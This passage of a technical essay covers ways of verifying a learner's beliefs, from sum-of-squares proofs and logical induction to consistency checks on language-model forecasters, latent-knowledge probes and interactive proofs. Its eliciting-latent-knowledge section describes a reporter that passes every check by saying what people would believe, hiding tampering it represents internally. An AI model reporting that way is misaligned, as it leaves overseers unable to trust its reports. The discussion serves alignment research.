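| Probability that each pair differs | Total | Correlation | Separate pair checks | Squares of degree 2 | Squares of degree 4 |
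|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | pass | caught | caught |
| 3/4 | 9/4 | −1/2 | pass | pass | caught |
| 2/3 | 2 | −1/3 | pass | pass | pass |

The beliefs in the last row are coherent because they describe a random choice among the six sets of answers that are neither all yes nor all no.

A learner with the beliefs in the middle row also loses money. The challenger sells the learner three tickets, one on each pair, for 2.25 in total, and at most two of them pay out. But the best upper bound on the payout that a verifier can prove if it accepts only squares of degree 2 is 2.25, the same amount the learner paid, so it can't rule out that the learner breaks even.

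Pair checks and degree-2 squares use the same stated numbers and differ only in how they combine them. The difference in their results grows with the number of questions. Among 101 questions there are 5,050 pairs, and at most 2,550 of them can have differing answers. A verifier that examines every group of three separately allows the learner to expect about 3,367 differing pairs. Checking the single square (s1 + … + s101)² lowers that limit to 2,550.25.

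### Sum-of-squares proofs

Fleming, Kothari and Pitassi (2019), in *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design*, set out the general theory. The learner accepts some constraints, each of the form "this polynomial is at least 0", about variables that take two values. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables that it multiplies together. A pseudo-expectation of even degree D gives every polynomial of degree at most D a number that is supposed to be its average value. It must satisfy four conditions:

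1. The number for a sum is the sum of the numbers, and multiplying a polynomial by a constant multiplies its number.
2. The constant 1 gets the number 1.
3. The square of any polynomial of degree at most D/2 gets a number that is at least 0.
4. So does any such square multiplied by a constraint, if the product has degree at most D.

Every probability distribution over answers that satisfy the constraints yields a pseudo-expectation. Some pseudo-expectations, such as the degree-2 matrix above, don't come from any such distribution. A pseudo-expectation is therefore a set of beliefs that passes every check of degree D, whether or not such a distribution could produce them.

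A sum-of-squares refutation is a way to write −1 as a sum whose terms are squares or squares multiplied by constraints. If some set of answers satisfied all the constraints, every term would be at least 0, so the total could not be −1.

A pseudo-expectation of degree D exists if and only if no refutation of degree D does. They cannot both exist, because applying the pseudo-expectation to the refutation would give −1 on one side and a number that is at least 0 on the other. Conversely, if there is no refutation, then −1 is not among the polynomials that the proof system can show to be at least 0 at degree D. A hyperplane therefore separates −1 from those polynomials, and its coefficients give the values of a pseudo-expectation.

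The theorem requires both sides to use the same even degree, high enough to include the constraints. Each variable must also take one of two values, and the proof may use this fact as the equation s² = 1 (or x² = x for values 0 and 1). These equations bound every product of variables, which rules out the case where −1 lies on the boundary of the set of provable polynomials. If the variables can be any real numbers, the theorem needs a further assumption, typically that the constraints provably keep the variables within a bounded region.

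A companion theorem is more useful when the learner states only a few probabilities, as it usually does. The largest value that pseudo-expectations of degree D allow for a quantity equals the smallest upper bound that proofs of degree D establish. In the triangle, both are 9/4 at degree 2. The proof is that 9/4 minus the number of differing pairs equals (s1 + s2 + s3)²/4, which is never negative. If the learner states a value between the true limit and the provable limit, the verifier cannot refute it.

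The learner also needs no unusual computing power to find such beliefs. For n questions, an algorithm finds a pseudo-expectation, up to a tiny error, in time of order n raised to a multiple of D. With 100 questions, a table of all products of up to two variables has 5,051 entries, and a table of products of up to four has about 4.1 million. So if the verifier can check degree 4, a learner with similar computing power can compute false beliefs that pass, wherever they exist.

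Finding a refutation usually takes about as long, but Fleming and colleagues warn against assuming this. O'Donnell found constraints with small coefficients for which every degree-2 proof of a certain inequality contains numbers too long to write down in polynomial time. Raghavendra and Weitz found a worse case, where a degree-2 proof exists but no proof with numbers of reasonable length has degree much below √n. They also gave conditions that rule this out, which many standard optimisation problems meet. A designer should check those conditions before relying on a degree limit, because a proof that nobody can write down can't be used to impose a penalty.

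### Parity equations

The belief that all three pairs differ has a much simpler refutation. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the learner is claiming that x1 + x2, x1 + x3 and x2 + x3 are all odd. These claims can't all be true, because the three sums together include each variable twice and so add up to an even number, while three odd numbers add up to an odd number.

When each equation has three variables, adding equations this way is far stronger than sums of squares. In random 3-XOR, there are n yes-or-no questions and a set of random equations. Each equation requires the number of yes answers among three randomly chosen questions to be odd or even, as decided by a coin toss. If the number of equations is a large enough multiple of n, almost certainly no set of answers satisfies many more than half of them. A learner that affirms them all is therefore badly wrong, and Gaussian elimination,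 which adds equations to cancel variables, proves in polynomial time that they can't all be true.

Grigoriev and, independently, Schoenebeck proved that sum-of-squares refutations of these systems need a degree proportional to n. At that degree the standard search takes exponential time. As in the previous section, the proof constructs a successful liar, this time by running a version of Gaussian elimination that discards any equation with more than D variables. The learner is certain of every parity that this procedure settles, and gives 50% to every other parity of at most D answers. It may therefore be certain of every equation on the list while giving 50% to each possible answer to any single question.

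These beliefs pass every square of degree D if the restricted elimination never reaches the contradiction "0 is odd". To see why, we write the answers as +1 and −1 again, so that each parity becomes a product. We put two products in the same group if the elimination has settled whether they are equal or opposite. The average of any permitted square is then a sum of ordinary squares, one for each group, so it can't be negative.

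The restricted elimination never reaches a contradiction. In a random system, any small set of equations involves many variables, most of which appear only once, so adding the equations produces a long one. Every derivation of a contradiction includes an equation whose length is proportional to n, and the restricted procedure discards that equation. Ordinary Gaussian elimination keeps it, which takes little memory because an equation in 1,000 variables can be written in about 1,000 bits.

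For other truths the advantage is reversed. Fleming and colleagues give a sum-of-squares refutation of degree 4 and polynomial size for the pigeonhole clauses, which need exponentially long refutations in resolution. Polynomial calculus, a system that derives polynomial equations from one another, handles parity equations easily because it can work modulo 2. But Razborov proved that it needs degree proportional to n for the pigeonhole clauses. A larger computing budget helps little when the proof system is unsuited to the problem, just as a larger width limit helped little in resolution.

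Accepting both Gaussian elimination and sum-of-squares checks works when the learner affirms definite equations, but not when it says only that 99% of the equations hold, without saying which. Gaussian elimination then has no fixed list of equations to test. Håstad proved that, in the worst case, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the equations can hold from systems where little more than half can. The sum-of-squares checks don't help either, because they can't distinguish the beliefs described above from beliefs that satisfy every equation.

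### Traders with limited time

So far, someone has had to choose a finite list of questions. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as arithmetic, and revises its probabilities every day as a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. Full coherence is too much to require of this reasoner, because it would have to be at least as sure of any theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, including theorems about digits of π that nobody has computed.

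Their weaker requirement is that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while keeping its possible losses bounded. Traders may buy or sell shares in sentences at the day's prices, and a share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that meets this requirement is a logical inductor.

Such traders force up the prices of theorems in any sequence that a polynomial-time program can write down. Suppose a program always outputs 0 or 1, and on day n the trader looks at the sentence "on input n, this program outputs 0 or 1". Each sentence has a proof, but the proof may appear long after day n. If the price on day n were below 0.90 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and collect 1. Its profit would grow without limit. So the price on day n must approach 1 as n grows, however late the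 proofs come. The trader must be able to write the sentences quickly, but it does not need to prove them.

The same reasoning applies to statistical patterns. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 0.10, because a trader could profit from any other lasting price by buying or selling every day. The traders do not force prices to reflect truths that only a very long computation can identify.

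The guarantee holds only in the long run, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A trader can earn 1,000 from the reasoner's early mistakes and nothing afterwards without violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. It could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 0.99 for the first billion days. The criterion therefore doesn't fix the price on any particular day, and training lasts a finite number of days. Their algorithm can run on a computer, though they describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

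Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then by Gödel's theorem the sentence that states their consistency is one of them. A share in such a sentence never pays out, yet traders still limit its price. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on, without ever spending more than 1 in total. No published theorem rules out that the sentence is true, so the criterion must count what the shares would be worth if it were, and that amount grows without limit. Selling as the price rises towards 1 works in the same way. The price therefore settles strictly between 0 and 1, but these arguments don't fix where, so a reasoner may treat an undecidable sentence as extremely unlikely for ever.

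### Consistency checks on language models

Researchers have run small, finite versions of these checks on language models since 2023. The checks are appealing because they need no answer key, so they work on forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. For a question and its negation, they measured the violation as how far the two probabilities' sum was from 1. For Bayes' rule, they used the square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A). They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 53% of negation pairs, and GPT-4 on 11%. On Bayes' rule, the rates were 69% and 59%, so GPT-4 improved much less on the harder check.

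Reducing violations of one consistency check did not reduce violations of the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%.

A simple distance has a flaw as a measure. It treats the pair 0.5 and 0.6 like the pair 0.89 and 0.01, because each sum is off by 0.1, although the second pair puts one event at 1% that the other forecast implies should be at 11%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore let a bettor trade under a logarithmic rule that makes errors near 0 and 1 more expensive. If the learner gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

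−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is about 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01. A check counted as failed at 0.01 or above. The reasoning model o1-mini was tested on ten kinds of check and failed between 18% and 66% of them, depending on the kind. It failed more than half of the negation checks.

They then compared violations with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One check tests whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Forecasters that violated it more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Violations of the negation check predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and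 −0.36 on the same two sets. For all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49.

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so some of this correlation probably reflects general ability. Paleka and colleagues report that the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency correlated with Brier scores only somewhat more strongly.

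The same problem affects the comparison by Andrews and Sarkar, who tested 15 newer models on the next day's return for a stock. They asked about 14 overlapping events, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in almost the same order as guaranteed profit did, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

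The variations on the test are more useful for designing a challenger. With the number of questions held fixed, GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when more logical relations connected the events. Irrelevant remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised incoherence up to tenfold. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. A challenger should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, where the learner can't adjust one answer to fit another.

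*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoids the problem of general ability by comparing answers within each model. The seven models read some evidence, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and gave the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, they gave the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the second set of answers should combine to equal the first. The direct and combined probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

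Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known true probability, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. We also can't tell from the gap alone which answer is wrong. Where the gap was large, the worse answer was usually the direct one for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the combined one for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

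Current models seldom fail the simplest checks. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated "A and B" as likelier than A in at most 10% of English test items, and three of them never did. But the same models failed 28% to 33% of the time on a check of whether their forecasts moved in the right direction as a cause got stronger. A verifier with a fixed list of checks will therefore find fewer and fewer errors, even while the learner's beliefs remain incoherent in ways the list doesn't cover.

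Early evidence gave little reason to think that enforcing consistency improves accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones, using their betting rule to measure distance. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Training for accuracy has had mixed effects on consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions cut an 8-billion-parameter model's betting losses by 15% overall and by 75% on the "A and B" check, but increased them on the negation check.

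Dragonevskiy traces part of the trouble to how language models first learn. Suppose half the authors in a training set assert a claim, half deny it, and writing style correlates with opinion. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in one style and 0.3 when asked in the other. A bettor who buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind won't remove the inconsistency, because the predictions are already perfect, so training has to compare the answers across styles.

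Dragonevskiy tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding the profit of the best available bettor to the training loss. The bets covered a claim and its negation, and the same claim in two question formats. The median guaranteed profit on negation fell from 0.33 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.003. But two of the four runs collapsed, achieving this with probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. In probes, some collapsed models gave every claim a probability of 50%, and others gave extreme, mutually consistent probabilities unrelated to the facts. When Dragonevskiy also penalised errors on claims whose truth was known, eight of ten runs avoided the collapse.

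## Choose the facts that tie consistent answers to the truth

Anchors, which are claims whose truth is known, kept most of Dragonevskiy's runs from collapsing, and a better verifier could not have replaced them. Suppose a verifier catches every inconsistency, however long the refutation. If the anchors don't imply some truth t, there is a possible world in which all the anchors hold and t is false. A learner that takes every answer from that world never contradicts itself or an anchor, so the verifier has nothing to penalise. So even a perfect verifier can force a learner to hold only the logical consequences of the anchors.

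### Two stories about a vault

Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The verifier knows two rules: an untampered camera shows the diamond only if it is there, and nobody tampers with the camera except to steal the diamond. The verifier can also look at the picture, so what the picture shows is an anchor. Two sets of answers fit that anchor and both rules:

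| Question | True answers | False but consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture show the diamond? | yes | yes |
| Has anyone tampered with the camera? | yes | no |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | no | yes |

A million more pictures would not rule out the false answers, because both sets of answers predict the same pictures. But if an inspector examines the lens and finds the photograph, that single anchor rules out the false set, so the learner has to report the theft even though nobody has opened the vault.

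### Searching for internal beliefs

A learner that gives the false answers may still represent the theft internally. If developers could find that representation, they might not need an inspector. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find such a representation using consistency alone, with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

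CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model reads each text, and the method records its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", to remove traces of the word itself. A probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average, over all questions, of

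(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by giving 0.5 to everything, so the squared minimum penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With these prompts, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues note that a prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the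 strangeness of the prompt may have caused the drop.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the answer key. They also describe a way to avoid using that bit. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them should be false, so the side where it puts "both statements are true" should be the false side. This only works if the two sides stand for true and false.

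### Any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the sides could stand for any feature that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Call the feature h, and consider the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its squared difference is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the squared minimum is 0 too. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss even if it reports only whether the number of letters is even.

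A second theorem starts from any probe, even one with a poor loss. For each question on which we want the opposite verdict, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The sum of the two probabilities stays equally far from 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical penalty for hedging, based on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which also stays the same. So we can produce any pattern of verdicts without changing the loss. With 100 questions, there are about 10³⁰ patterns.

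These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a weighted sum of activations may not be able to express most of them, and training might still favour the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler clustering methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". The paper next inserted a sentence in which a character, Alice, calls the review positive or negative, again at random. The probes recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although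 they may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answer about companies while staying accurate on other topics. The clustering methods stayed accurate on both. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before it had an effect. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answer.

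More consistency conditions would exclude some of these features, such as "Banana" and "Shed", which don't obey the rules for "and" and "or". But Alice's opinions might obey them, as might those of a political party or a religion. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because these beliefs help predict what people write. A stronger verifier could rule out everything except the beliefs of coherent people and still be unable to choose among them.

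### When the truth is what the model finds first

Consistent falsehoods would do little harm if training usually found the truth first. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, offer the best evidence that it sometimes does. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for labels with a high score on

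α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of inconsistent pairs),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Consider four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Consistency requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The model finds it easiest to predict the labels from one another when honesty and correct code are both the harmless options, so that labelling gets the highest score.

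Checking every possible labelling would take too long. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs any inconsistencies, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the results:

| Task | CCS | Coherence maximisation | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
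| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing an author's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The outside labels for replies came from single human annotators, and the others came from answer keys. On the gender task, people scored only about 60%, so the model's labels were better than any the annotators could have supplied.

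No example came with a true label. The designers supplied the wording of the task and a simple rule, for example that two different answers can't both be right. Without the rule, results got only moderately worse on the misconceptions task, but when choosing between replies, the model nearly always gave every example the same label. Even starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately on the misconceptions task.

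Here, pretraining was the main thing tying consistent answers to the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this reading by proving that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generated the data. When they don't, making the answers consistent doesn't lead the model to the right ones. For example, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing.

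### Tests with harder datasets

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the datasets in these studies were favourable because truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, clustering, and a relative of coherence maximisation that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested probes trained on easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and several combinations of methods.

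In one experiment, maths problems included a remark that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random, to make another feature prominent. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, the loss was less than 5 points when the punctuation of one answer was altered and less than 2 when its tense was changed, presumably because those features are less prominent to the model. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the verdicts of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only ensembles of many clustering probes avoided this.

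The test of unbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. A method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On maths solutions, CCS did worse than with balanced data when all the training examples were correct, but as well or better when all were incorrect.

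The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the overall spread in scores that came from the maths, which would be 50% if both kinds of claim received the same distribution of scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but none of the methods that worked without labels for the task reached 60%, so their scores were about as extreme for the politics as for the maths.

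Many of these tests used small datasets with artificial distractions, and none involved fine-tuning the model. But they show that success on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a method will find the truth when another feature is more prominent.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

Anchors can also fail when they are plentiful and all correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model, the predictor, that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner searches for actions whose forecasts look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may represent the tampering even though the forecast pictures look fine. The designer therefore trains a reporter to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. The anchors are simple cases in which people know what happened.

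Two very different reporters get all of those cases right. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls one of them direct translation, which maps the predictor's model of the world onto concepts people use. The other is the human simulator, which translates only the observations and then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the vault, direct translation reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

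Consistency checks don't separate the two, at least if the simulated person's beliefs are consistent. Nor do further anchors of the same kind, because the human simulator is right whenever people are. Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a counterexample:

- **Improve the people.** With more time, better instruments and help from AI, people could judge harder cases, which would supply harder anchors. But *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a possible gap between what a trained network can understand and what people could learn through science with similar computing power. In that gap, a reporter can simulate the best-informed people available and still be wrong.
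- **Prefer simple or fast reporters.** This helps if direct translation is simpler or faster. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, simulating a person may take less work.
- **Reward variety.** A person who sees the same picture gives the same answer, whereas direct translation should respond to differences inside the predictor. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives this counterexample: a reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, pick some possible world that fits the picture, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers vary, and they are consistent, but they describe an invented world.
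- **Run the reporter backwards.** Given questions and answers, it would have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, which ought to be easier from true answers. But it could imagine the scene as a person would, fill in the part of the state that matches the picture, and guess the rest.

These counterexamples show what could happen in the worst case, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces a human simulator. The closest evidence above is the probes that learned Alice's answers, but the experimenters had put Alice's views in the prompt.

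### Spreading truth from known facts

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses logic to extend a set of seed statements. The model writes further statements that the seeds imply or contradict, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then picks the most probable set of truth values that respects these relations and trains the model on the result. If a seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its truth value, which makes the seed an anchor.

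Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 77.2% on a test of factual claims after ordinary fine-tuning with 20 labelled claims, and 80.6% after deductive closure training with the same 20. When the model wrote its own seed claims and had no outside labels, deductive closure training scored 83.5%, compared with 71.7% for prompting alone. The unlabelled run may have done better than the labelled one because it produced 586 training statements rather than 40. Pooling both sets gave 84.9%. Consistency also mattered, because the unlabelled version scored only 77.5% without the step that chooses compatible truth values.

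Akyürek and colleagues prove a condition under which a model can improve from its own seed answers. If those answers are correct with probability at least p, a correct seed must multiply the chance of a right answer to the related question by at least 1/p on average. For seeds that are right 80% of the time, that factor is 1.25. The factor is much larger for subjects the model usually gets wrong, so outside anchors are most useful for those subjects.

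The model learned only some of what the true statements implied. After ordinary training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, it could name the parent's child only 2.2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%. For pairs of a person and a description, such as a politician and an office, the model answered reversed questions correctly only 10.7% or 15.7% of the time, depending on the direction. The method followed just one layer of implications from each seed.

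False anchors spread in the same way. Another experiment used deliberately false "updates" to the model's knowledge as seeds, then tested the model on questions whose answers depended on several facts. With ten updates, the model gave the intended answers 0.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 updates, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the technique could train a model to produce logically consistent misinformation.

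Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, build the rules into the training loss. For each rule, they add up the probability that the model assigns to every combination of truth values the rule permits, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that total. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". Let a be the model's probability that a daffodil is a flower and b its probability that a daffodil is mortal. The rule forbids only one combination, so the loss is

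−log(1 − a(1 − b)).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. Training can reduce the loss by raising b, but it can also reduce it to zero by lowering a until the model denies that daffodils are flowers. If the designer supplies "a daffodil is a flower" as a known fact, only one combination remains, and the loss becomes −log(ab), which reaches zero only if the model accepts both statements.

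A consistency score can also reward a model for not believing a rule's condition. *BeliefBank* (2021), the source of many of Calanzone and colleagues' facts and rules, measures inconsistency as the share of rules a model breaks among those whose condition it believes. A broken rule therefore drops out of the count if the model stops believing its condition.

When few facts were available, models trained with Calanzone and colleagues' loss were more factual and more consistent than models fine-tuned on the facts alone. They also did better than models that rely on an external logic solver to correct their answers. Some of the improvement extended to facts outside the training set about similar things. Calanzone and colleagues expect that a model that learns an albatross can fly will infer that a cockerel can too. That doesn't follow logically, and the same similarity might lead a model to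 conclude that a penguin can fly, so a designer who relies on this kind of generalization should check it with separate anchors.

### How many anchors, and which ones

The number of anchors needed depends on how the questions are connected. If 1,000 questions are unrelated, each needs its own anchor. In the earlier chain of implications, if every statement is true, anchoring x1 and the steps forces all the other answers, but anchoring x1000 and the steps forces none of them. If every statement is false, anchoring x1000 and the steps forces the whole chain.

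A designer who doesn't know the connections can choose anchors at random. If a false story gives wrong answers to 1% of the questions from which the anchors are drawn, 299 anchors have a 95% chance of catching it. For a million such stories, 1,673 anchors have the same chance of catching them all. The number of rival stories therefore matters much less than how often each one is wrong on questions the designer can settle. The human simulator is never wrong on questions that people judge correctly, so no number of anchors drawn from those questions will catch it.

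Anchors should therefore be facts on which a likely false story and the truth disagree. A designer can use common misconceptions to rule out popular opinion. The anchors must include true and false statements from each political side to rule out political leaning. Number comparisons can't rule it out because they have no political leaning, which may be why the probe trained on them still sorted political statements by party.

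Several tests can reveal that a learner has settled on the wrong story:

1. Change something that has no bearing on the truth, such as the professor's opinion, and ask again. If the answer follows the opinion, the learner is tracking the wrong thing. This test needs no answer key.
2. Train several times from different random starting points. The split among CCS probes revealed that more than one consistent story was available. Agreement is less informative, because when Alice stated an opinion outright, the probes mostly agreed with Alice.
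3. Include questions that have no answer, and see whether the learner's confidence falls.
4. Keep some anchors out of training, especially from subjects that the training anchors don't cover.

Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure may stay hidden in the cases that matter most, because nobody has true labels for them. Designers can create some cases with known labels, for example by staging thefts in the vault with a photograph over the camera lens and a hidden scale under the diamond. A reporter that simulates someone watching the camera footage would fail on these cases. But if the scale's readings also serve as training labels, the reporter can pass by simulating someone who sees both the footage and the readings. Designers should therefore keep at least one kind of sensor out of training, so that they can use its readings to test what the reporter has learned.

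## Extend the verifier by questioning one prover

More anchors don't help with a truth whose shortest proof is too long for the verifier to read. But the verifier can check many such claims by asking a prover randomly chosen questions. In training, the challenger can act as the prover and try to convince the verifier of a truth that the learner denies.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) illustrates the idea with graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs match if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a short written proof that they match. No known type of short written proof works for every pair of graphs that don't match.

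A verifier can check that two graphs don't match by tossing a coin in secret to choose one of them, shuffling its labels, and asking the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs don't match, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they do match, the copy could equally have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. A transcript of the exchange would convince nobody else, because anyone who knew the coin tosses could have written down the right answers.

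### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check uses random questions to check a long sum. A small example is the sum of f(x, y) = x + y − xy over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1, with all arithmetic done modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder on division by 101). On these inputs, f is 1 if x or y is 1, and 0 if both are 0, so it is an arithmetical version of "x or y". The sum is 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true.

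A verifier could easily add four numbers itself, but with 100 variables the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms. Sum-check avoids the addition by removing one variable at a time:

1. The prover sends a formula g(X), which it says equals f(X, 0) + f(X, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and sends it. The prover must now show that f(r, 0) + f(r, 1) equals g(r).
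3. The prover sends a formula h(Y), which it says equals f(r, Y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) equals g(r).
4. The verifier picks a second random number s, works out f(r, s) for itself, and checks that it equals h(s).

An honest prover sends g(X) = X + 1. This passes the first check because g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, and the later checks succeed too.

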